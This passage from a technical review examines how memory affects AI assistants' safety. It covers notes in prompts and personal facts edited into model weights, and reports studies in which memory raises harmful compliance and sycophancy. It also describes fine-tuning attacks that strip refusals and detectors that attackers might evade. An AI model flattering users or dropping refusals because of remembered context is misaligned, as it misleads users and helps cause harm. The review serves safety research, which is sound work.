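Other requests are much milder. One asks why the president is stupid, and another argues for eating pets after they die, so part of the increase may come from a chattier model going along with rude or odd remarks. The smallest increases are also uncertain, because the paper gives GPT-4o-mini's rate without memory as 23.1% in most places but 19.0% in one table, a gap as large as the increase with Mem0.

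### Privacy, and how much detail the notes hold

Privacy didn't follow the general pattern. In the main test, the histories contained no addresses or phone numbers, so the assistants had little to reveal, and the privacy rate fell in several combinations. When Guo and colleagues added invented personal details to the histories, GPT-4o's rate with A-Mem rose from 7.4% to 26.8%, and Qwen3-235B's from 18.6% to 43.8%. In the sample privacy request, though, a user filling in a form asks what address the assistant has on record. If Ines asked that, she would want the answer, so the rate measures a real risk only if somebody else might be using her account.

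Guo and colleagues also conclude that detailed notes do more harm than abstract ones, because details give a model more material for explaining a request as harmless. Mem0, which they describe as storing abstract notes, had the lowest rate of the five systems for every model except GPT-4o. But in their examples, MemOS returns general statements about the user's love of nature, while Mem0 returns short dated fragments such as "Learned lots of techniques". Mem0 may do less harm because its notes contain little information.

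GPT-4o-mini gave harmful answers more often when the system fetched more of LD-Agent's notes. The rate was 25.1% of requests with one note, 28.1% with three and 31.2% with ten. With three notes, adding a description of the user's personality raised the rate from 28.1% to 33.6%.

### Why would a hobby make a request look acceptable?

Guo and colleagues call their explanation intent legitimation. The model uses facts about the user to guess why they are asking, and a harmless background suggests a harmless reason. If Ines asked how to disable a tram's brakes, the model might treat it as a question about her work.

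They tested this by adding conversations on one theme, such as depression or money trouble, to some of the histories. GPT-4o's harmful answers rose mainly in the categories that matched the added theme. They also wrote 1,986 harmful requests that drew on each person's life. Without memory, Qwen3-235B answered 11.4% of these harmfully, about the same rate as for the general requests. With MemOS, it answered 29.3% harmfully. The rate for Deborah, who has lost people close to her and leans on the assistant emotionally, rose from 15.8% to 40.8%. For Evan, whose conversations are mostly about daily routine, it rose from 6.6% to 15.9%.

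Finally, they found the direction that best separated Qwen3-8B's internal states for known harmful and harmless requests, then checked where the benchmark's requests fell along it. Adding notes moved the harmful requests towards the harmless end.

Intent legitimation probably explains some of the rise, but not all of it, because many of the notes that accompanied harmful answers gave no reason for the request. In one example, a user asked how to alter a pottery kiln to melt identifying marks off metal. The model refused without memory but helped when its notes described hiking, cycling and family camping trips. Any friendly text might have had the same effect, and might also have changed the model's internal states. PS-Bench can't rule this out because it doesn't test the model with a stranger's notes or unrelated text of the same length.

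### A short biography can have the opposite effect

Yildirim (2026) found in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* that personal context made models slightly more cautious. The test used AgentHarm, which has 176 tasks for models that can use tools such as search, each with a harmful and a harmless version. Before each task, Yildirim added a few sentences in which the user mentions being a project coordinator who reads, watches films and sometimes travels.

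Scores for completing harmful tasks generally fell and refusals rose, though the changes were modest. The models also did worse on harmless tasks, where GPT-5.2's average score dropped from 62.3% to 55.7%. Adding the sentence "I have a mental health condition" often strengthened these effects, but not reliably.

Both studies tested DeepSeek-V3.2. Its harmful answers more than doubled with every memory system in PS-Bench but fell slightly with Yildirim's biography. The studies differ in several ways that could explain this. Yildirim's biography was the same for every task and unrelated to any of them, while PS-Bench's memory systems searched for notes related to each request. PS-Bench also told the models to reply in a natural, spoken tone. If the software put Ines's three facts in every prompt, they would be more like Yildirim's biography.

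### Remembered context and agreeableness

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with the user when it shouldn't. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested whether memory increases it. They wrote 3,298 messages in which an invented user makes a doubtful claim, and counted how often 14 models failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting.

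Putting a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the message raised the rate by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The rate rose for all 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person changed the rate little, and a long unrelated conversation about science and coding lowered it by 1.5 points. These controls, which PS-Bench lacks, show that the increase comes from the profile's information about this user.

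The effect also depended on where the profile appeared. The total rise was 2.4 points when about 32,000 tokens of science conversation separated the profile from the message. The users were synthetic and the messages were designed to invite agreement, so the figures show how sensitive the models are but not how often this happens in practice.

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students spend two weeks asking a chatbot whatever they normally would, about 90 queries each. They condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile, then gave models ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum, all cases where members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the poster had done anything wrong.

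Adding a memory profile raised that share by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 and Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction had more effect than the information in the profile. Unrelated text also raised the share for some models, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout. This conflicts with the fall that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured, though the two studies used different models and kinds of question.

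True and relevant notes can cause the same problem. *Memadapter* (2026) reports a test using only accurate notes that were highly relevant to the question. Accuracy fell from 96.0% without the notes to 77.3% with them, and every answer that changed from right to wrong followed the note. The questions came from benchmarks built to expose this weakness, so the drop would be smaller in everyday use.

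### Separating the fact from the writing of it

If an assistant with Ines's facts in its weights answered more harmful requests, there would be two possible causes. The content of the facts could be responsible, as PS-Bench suggests for notes, or the change to the weights could have disturbed the model whatever the facts were. An experiment with four versions of the same model could separate them:

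- one with no memory
- one with the facts in its prompt
- one with the facts written into its weights
- one with a random change to its weights, as large as the change in the third version and in the same layers

All four would answer the same harmful requests, along with harmless ones that sound dangerous.

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Facts in prompt, against no memory | Reading the facts is enough to change refusals |
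| Random change, against no memory | Disturbing the weights by this amount changes refusals, whatever the change encodes |
| Facts in weights, against random change | The edit does something that its size alone doesn't explain |
| Facts in weights, against facts in prompt | Where the operator stores the same facts matters |

As a made-up example, suppose the model answers 4% of harmful requests with no memory, 9% with the facts in the prompt, 5% after the random change to its weights, and 12% with the facts written into its weights. Reading the facts adds 5 points and disturbing the weights adds 1. If the two effects simply added up, the edited model would answer about 10%, so the other 2 points would come from something specific to how the edit changes the weights.

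That sum assumes that a fact in the weights influences the model as much as a note in the prompt does. It may have less influence, because edited models often state a new fact correctly but fail to use it in their reasoning. A fact with less influence would be less likely to make a request look legitimate. Researchers would have to check both whether each version of the model can recite the facts and how well it uses them.

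In a fifth version, the researchers would use the same editing method to write scrambled facts into the model. This would help interpret the third row of the table, because an edit differs from random noise in form as well as content. Anand ran a similar control by training the model to give each fact another fact's answer. After 100 edits with an aggressively trained LoRA, the scrambled facts reduced the spread of the model's scores about as much as the intended ones did, to a little under half its original size. For that method, the damage came from the training procedure. At 1,000 edits, the scrambled facts wrecked the model, so the comparison was meaningless.

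No published study seems to have measured refusals in all four versions: the unedited model, the model with edited weights, the model with matched noise, and the model with the facts in its prompt. Anand tested the first three but measured how models judge documents. Chen and colleagues compared prejudiced sentences in the prompt with the same sentences in the weights, but they measured bias and had no noise control. Feng and colleagues measured harmful answers with and without weight updates, but they used hostile messages and had no noise control.

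To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 6%, the experiment would need about 1,900 independent requests for each version, more than twice as many as in PS-Bench's main set.

### What an operator can do with a note

Researchers have found that notes in the prompt substantially weaken refusals in some systems, but the effect of writing ordinary personal facts into weights is mostly unmeasured so far. There is therefore no evidence that notes weaken refusals less than writing facts into weights does. The advantage of notes is that an operator can see and remove them.

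*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that current assistants increasingly store memories as text and insert them directly into the prompt. Ines could read that text and notice that it still lists her as working in a bakery. Jain and colleagues suggest showing users their memory profile, marking which details shaped an answer, and letting them reduce the personalisation.

An operator can also leave notes out of a particular request. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) found that removing all notes strongly reduced sycophancy but also made answers much less accurate, while filtering notes selectively preserved considerably more accuracy. For Ines, a filter that removed the note about her allergy when she asked about dinner would be worse than a model that agreed with her too often.

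Deleting a note doesn't necessarily delete its effects. Guo and colleagues point out that if a model gives a harmful answer, the memory system may save that exchange, which could make the next harmful request look normal. They didn't test this, but if it happens, an operator who deleted only the original note would leave the saved exchange in place.

Even so, notes are much easier to investigate than weights. If an answer looks wrong, the operator can resend the request without one of the notes and see what changes. Testing changes to the weights piece by piece may reveal nothing. When Anand applied MEMIT's changes to one layer at a time, each had almost no effect on the model's judgement, and the damage appeared only when changes to several layers were combined.

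## What can prevent, detect or undo the damage?

An operator can limit side effects while writing a fact, test the model afterwards, or remove the fact. Researchers have built tools for each, but developed nearly all of them on public facts or general training data, and few of their tests counted refusals.

### Editing only along unused directions

MEMIT balances storing new facts against preserving old ones. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) instead tried to prevent any damage to the old facts.

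They start with *K*₀, a matrix whose columns are the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia. Some directions barely occur in those keys. To find them, they compute the eigenvectors of *K*₀*K*₀ᵀ, which are directions at right angles to one another, each with a number (its eigenvalue) that shows how heavily the keys use it. They put the directions with eigenvalues below 0.01 into a matrix *Û* and build the projector

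*P* = *ÛÛ*ᵀ.

Multiplying a key by *P* keeps only the part of it that lies along the unused directions, so *Pk*₀ is practically zero for any key *k*₀ in the sample. If the weight change has the form Δ̃*P*, then

(*W* + Δ̃*P*)*k*₀ = *Wk*₀,

and the old fact keeps its value. The change that writes the new facts is

Δ = *RK*₁ᵀ*P*(*K*ₚ*K*ₚᵀ*P* + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ*P* + *I*)⁻¹.

As in MEMIT's formula, *K*₁ holds the new keys and *R* the gaps between the wanted and current values. *K*ₚ holds the keys of facts written in earlier rounds, which the formula is designed to preserve, and *I* keeps the change small. *P* doesn't depend on the new facts, so the operator computes it only once, and the method takes little more time than MEMIT.

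The made-up keys used earlier to explain ROME's leak also show what *P* does. Ines's key, *k*∗, is (1, 0), and the protected input's key is (0.6, 0.8). For a single fact, the change that a key *k* receives is proportional to *k*∗ᵀ*Pk*. This is 0.64 for Ines's key and 0 for the protected input's, so the protected input receives none of the change, compared with 9% under the softer penalty. But for an input with the key (0.8, −0.6), which the sample doesn't cover, the value is 0.8, so that input receives 125% as much of the change as Ines's key does.

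Fang and colleagues wrote 2,000 CounterFact facts into the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, in batches of 100. The model preferred the new answer for 98.9% of the edits, compared with 65.7% when they used MEMIT. Its scores on six general language and knowledge tests held steady through 3,000 edits. But on prompts about similar subjects, it preferred the right answer only 67.9% of the time, down from 89.5% before editing. This drop occurred outside the guarantee, which covers keys like those in the sample.

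The sample may also not cover requests for help with a nerve agent, since it consists of encyclopedia facts. An operator could add the keys of harmful requests to *K*₀ before computing *P*. Fang and colleagues suggest that their projection might help with safety, but they didn't test this. Protecting more directions would leave less room for new facts.

### After thousands of edits

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same success rates. They then extended it to 10,000 edits on four models and ran additional tests after every 1,000. One was XSTest, which mixes requests that a model should refuse with harmless ones that sound dangerous. This comes closer than the studies described earlier to a direct test of whether ordinary factual edits weaken refusals.

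Llama 3 8B had the highest XSTest score at the start and kept it until about 5,000 edits, when the score fell sharply to the level of the other three models. The scores of GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 3B dropped a little at first and then barely changed.

These results are hard to interpret for several reasons. GPT-J and GPT-2 XL were never trained to refuse requests, so editing couldn't have weakened any trained refusals. Suresh and Hariharan refer to the Llama models by the names of the base versions, which also lack that training. If they used those versions, the fall in the score doesn't measure a loss of trained refusals either. The score also counts both kinds of error together, so it doesn't show whether the edited model refused too little or too much. Finally, the edited models wrote incoherent text after only 2,000 edits, and Suresh and Hariharan couldn't tell whether the editing or a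 fault in the published code was responsible.

The edits themselves also degraded. At 5,000 edits, all four models preferred the new answer about half the time, which is chance level. By 10,000, GPT-J had recovered to 97.8% and Llama 3 8B to 69.4%. The recovery might be an artefact, but Lyu and colleagues independently measured 66.8% for Llama 3 8B at 10,000 edits.

AlphaEdit may also reach its limit well before 5,000 edits. In Anand's test, 1,000 edits with AlphaEdit left a Qwen model near chance on MMLU. Fang and colleagues saw no such loss at 3,000 edits, but they used different models. An operator would therefore have to find the limit for each model.

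Some models don't suit the method. On Gemma 2, the new answer came out ahead only 45% of the time after 2,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan attribute this to a step that rescales the output of each of the model's feed-forward blocks, so a change to the weights no longer simply adds to the result. The method also failed on Phi-3, but the unedited Phi-3 gave "Paris" and "Berlin" about the same probability in their set-up, so the test may have been flawed.

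Lyu and colleagues offer an explanation for the decline. AlphaEdit never updates *P*, so the facts it writes don't become protected in the way the original ones are. Only the *K*ₚ term defends them, and as that term grows it competes with each new fact. Their method, EvoEdit, updates the projector after every batch:

*P*ₜ = *P*ₜ₋₁ − *Q*ₜ*Q*ₜᵀ,

where the columns of *Q*ₜ are the previously unused directions that the latest facts now occupy. After 10,000 edits, Llama 3 8B preferred the new answer for 98.3% of them. EvoEdit was also faster, taking 662 seconds to compute 500 edits one at a time, compared with 1,314 for AlphaEdit.

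This protection could make it hard to store several facts about one user. Ines's allergy, doctor and job have nearly the same key, because the key comes from her name. Once EvoEdit has stored the allergy, it blocks changes along that key, so it could hardly write the doctor's name. With AlphaEdit, if two keys were identical, the second fact would move the output at most halfway to its target, because the formula gives the first fact equal weight. These predictions follow from the equations, and neither team tested them.

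EVK-Align, the penalty on shifts close to the edited prompt, can run on top of AlphaEdit, though it improved the scores only slightly.

### Keeping an adapter away from refusals

Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, studied how ordinary LoRA training affects a model's refusals. They trained probes on the 7-billion-weight Llama-2 chat model to tell harmful prompts with safe replies from harmless exchanges. After LoRA training, the same probes were more than 10% less accurate in every layer. They concluded that the adapter had changed the internal signals that trigger a refusal.

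Their remedy adds a fixed matrix to the adapter. They run about 300 harmful prompts with safe replies through a layer of the original model and find the main directions of its outputs, which become the columns of a matrix *U*. Then they compute

*C* = *I* − *UU*ᵀ

and pass everything the adapter adds through it:

*h* = *W*₀*x* + *C*(*BA* − *B*₀*A*₀)*x*.

*B*₀ and *A*₀ are the adapter's starting values. If a layer's output had only two numbers and harmful prompts used the first, an adapter that would have added (0.3, 0.5) would add (0, 0.5) instead.

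*C* makes training harder, so SaLoRA calculates the adapter's starting values from the layer's own weights and a small sample of the training data. Li, Si and colleagues report that SaLoRA preserved safety better than other adapter methods and did as well or better on the tasks it was trained for.

*C* depends only on the original model and the harmful prompts, so an operator could compute it once and use it for every user's personal adapter. But the adapter can still change the model's response to a harmful request along the other directions, and a later layer may turn that change into a failure to refuse.

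*RefusalGuard* uses a penalty instead of a fixed block. Its starting point is earlier evidence that a small group of directions in the model's hidden state controls refusals. It leaves the model's weights frozen and trains small modules that turn the hidden state *h* of chosen tokens into a new state *h̃*. The training loss includes an extra term,

‖*P*ᵣ(*h̃* − *h*)‖²,

where *P*ᵣ picks out the part of a change that lies along the refusal directions. Training can therefore still alter refusals if the gain on the task is large enough.

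To justify the design, the researchers trained Llama-3.1 8B on ten harmful examples. As training progressed, harmful requests activated the refusal directions less strongly, the directions rotated, a growing share of each update fell along them, and the attack success rate rose.

Ines's facts are more like the harmless mathematics problems the researchers also used for training. They report that with RefusalGuard, attack success rates stayed close to those of the original models and task scores remained competitive. They don't show that harmless data damages a model through the same internal changes as the ten harmful examples.

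The penalty also applies only to the training text, which for Ines would be sentences about sesame and trams, but it may still help preserve refusals of harmful requests. Each module can move the hidden state only along a few learned directions. If training keeps those from overlapping with the refusal directions on Ines's sentences, they should mostly not overlap on a harmful request either.

### Choosing the training examples

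*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* keeps the training method and changes the data. It sorts 15,000 harmless instructions and answers by the size of the gradient each produced and trains models on 3,000 of them. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the models then answered.

| Training examples | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.1 | 3.2 |
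| Largest gradients | 18.4 | 15.1 |
| Random choice | 12.7 | 9.8 |
| Gradients near the median | 5.8 | 4.9 |

Their selection method drops examples with unusually high or low loss, then keeps the 20% of each batch closest to the median gradient. It needs no harmful data, but the software must compute a gradient for about two-thirds of the candidates. They also trained Qwen3-4B on four tasks in a row. Afterwards, the model answered 6.0% of harmful requests, compared with 11.8% after random selection and 16.6% with no selection. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients reduced this to 3.0%, but lowered task scores by 1.8 points.

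This method is poorly suited to personal facts. The examples with the largest gradients were mostly short-answer tasks, where the training answer is a few words long but the model would normally write a paragraph. "Who is my doctor?" followed by "Dr. Halloran" is that kind of example. The filter also removes the examples the model predicts least well, and no model could have predicted the doctor's name. An operator who kept only a fifth of Ines's facts might lose the one about the allergy.

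A more workable version would phrase each fact in about ten ways, including full sentences in the assistant's usual style, and keep the two phrasings that produce moderate gradients. Nobody seems to have tried this.

### Checking the model after a write

Antonelli and colleagues propose a check that doesn't require the model to write anything. The operator keeps a private set of harmful requests, each paired with the start of an answer that complies. The system measures the model's perplexity on these openings before and after an update. Lower perplexity means the openings have become more likely, and the system flags the update if the fall exceeds a threshold set for that model.

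Antonelli and colleagues designed their detector for deliberate attacks, such as training a model on five harmful requests paired with the opening words of a willing answer. Seven models trained this way answered an average of 95% of harmful requests at least once in ten tries. The researchers report that the detector caught their basic attacks at a high rate and rarely flagged harmless updates, but they warn that it probably wouldn't stop an attacker who knew about it and adapted.

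The rarer harmful updates are, the lower a detector's false alarm rate needs to be. Suppose a hypothetical detector catches 98% of harmful updates and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 10 of 100,000 updates are harmful, it flags about 10 harmful updates and 1,000 harmless ones.

For Ines, the check can miss an edit that damages the model. Such an edit generally makes all text harder to predict, so perplexity on the harmful answers would rise and the detector would not flag it. An operator could address this by also measuring perplexity on ordinary text and on a set of refusals.

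A fuller check repeats the refusal, bias and capability tests after every batch of writes, as Suresh and Hariharan did for refusals and capability. This takes about 1,900 requests for each version of the model, as estimated earlier, so an operator that kept separate weights for 100,000 users and tested each version weekly would need 190 million answers a week. Testing a sample of users would be practical, but it could miss a user whose facts do harm.

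### Taking a fact back out

An operator who has saved each weight change can't always remove a fact by subtracting its change, because two facts may share a key. For example, one edit might make Ines's key return the value *v*₁ for "baker", and a later edit might change that to *v*₂ for "tram driver". The second edit adds only the difference, *v*₂ − *v*₁, so subtracting the first edit leaves *Wk* + *v*₂ − *v*₁. This is neither her new job nor the original model's answer.

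Restoring the original weights and writing the remaining facts again is safer. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, AlphaEdit took 22 seconds to compute the weight changes for 500 facts in batches of 100. But the operator then needs a separate list of the user's facts, the kind of file that parametric memory was meant to replace.

*Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where someone has only the edited model, without the original weights or a full record of the edits. An earlier method by Youssef and others uses singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple parts, each a column times a row, ordered by size. Edits mostly end up in the largest parts, so deleting those parts removes all the edits, including any the operator wanted to keep.

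Jiang and colleagues keep the large parts but multiply each number in those parts' columns and rows by a gate between 0 and 1. They train the gates so that, for the facts to be removed, the model's predictions match those of a copy with the large parts deleted. They also penalize changes at every token except the last one in the subject's name.

With this method, GPT-2 XL gave the same answer as before for 74% of the ROME edits meant to stay. Deleting the large parts preserved only 21%, while re-editing, a simpler baseline, preserved 85%. The paper concludes that the method can separate a "moderate" number of edits, but someone must first identify the unwanted ones.

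Reversing a fact this way might not undo its side effects. The penalty discourages changes to the model's behaviour at other tokens, which includes any effects the edit has had on other requests. The researchers tested whether general knowledge and language skills survive the reversal, but did not test refusals. Letting stored facts fade, as Vijayvargiya and Lokesh do, might deal with side effects better.

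### Editing a model to refuse more

Knowledge editing can also strengthen refusals. In *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) edited models using a single example, consisting of a harmful request worded to get past safeguards, an unsafe answer and a safe one. Their method, DINM, finds the layer where the model's internal states for the two answers differ most. It then trains one matrix in that layer so that the model gives the safe answer, with a penalty for changing the model's reply to an ordinary question.

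Editing with DINM raised the share of safe answers on other harmful questions and other tricks of wording from 43.5% to 86.7% for the Llama-2 chat model and from 47.3% to 96.8% for Mistral. Some of the gain may come from a short instruction that DINM adds to every user's request. After the edit, Mistral's score on trivia questions fell from 51.2% to 47.5%, and its score on summarising fell from 16.4 to 13.0. The side-effect tests didn't include harmless requests that sound dangerous, so they could have missed an increase in unnecessary refusals.

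Changing one matrix with DINM can shift a model's refusals across many topics, whereas Hazra and colleagues' harmful ROME edits barely affected other topics. DINM selects a layer by contrasting safe and unsafe answers, while ROME targets the place that stores a fact. Writing an ordinary fact about Ines into the model is much more like a ROME edit.

Later researchers have mostly used other approaches. SaLoRA and RefusalGuard protect a model's existing refusals during further training. Jiang and colleagues discuss editing and safety mainly in terms of attackers who plant harmful facts. It is unclear whether a safety edit like DINM's would survive a long series of later factual edits.

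### How close the tests come to a personal memory

Only AlphaEdit has a trial on personal information, the survey answers in *PersonaEdit*. The table compares what the tests of each remedy covered.

| Remedy | Personal facts | Many successive writes | Models released since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | Survey answers only | Up to 10,000 | No |
| EvoEdit | No | Up to 10,000 | No |
| SaLoRA | No | No | No |
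| RefusalGuard | No | No | Mainly 2024 models |
| Gradient-based selection | No | Four tasks in a row | Yes, Qwen3-4B |
| Perplexity detector | No | No, each update starts afresh | Qwen3 models in the same study |
| Selective reversal | No | A moderate number | No |
| DINM | No | No, one edit | No |
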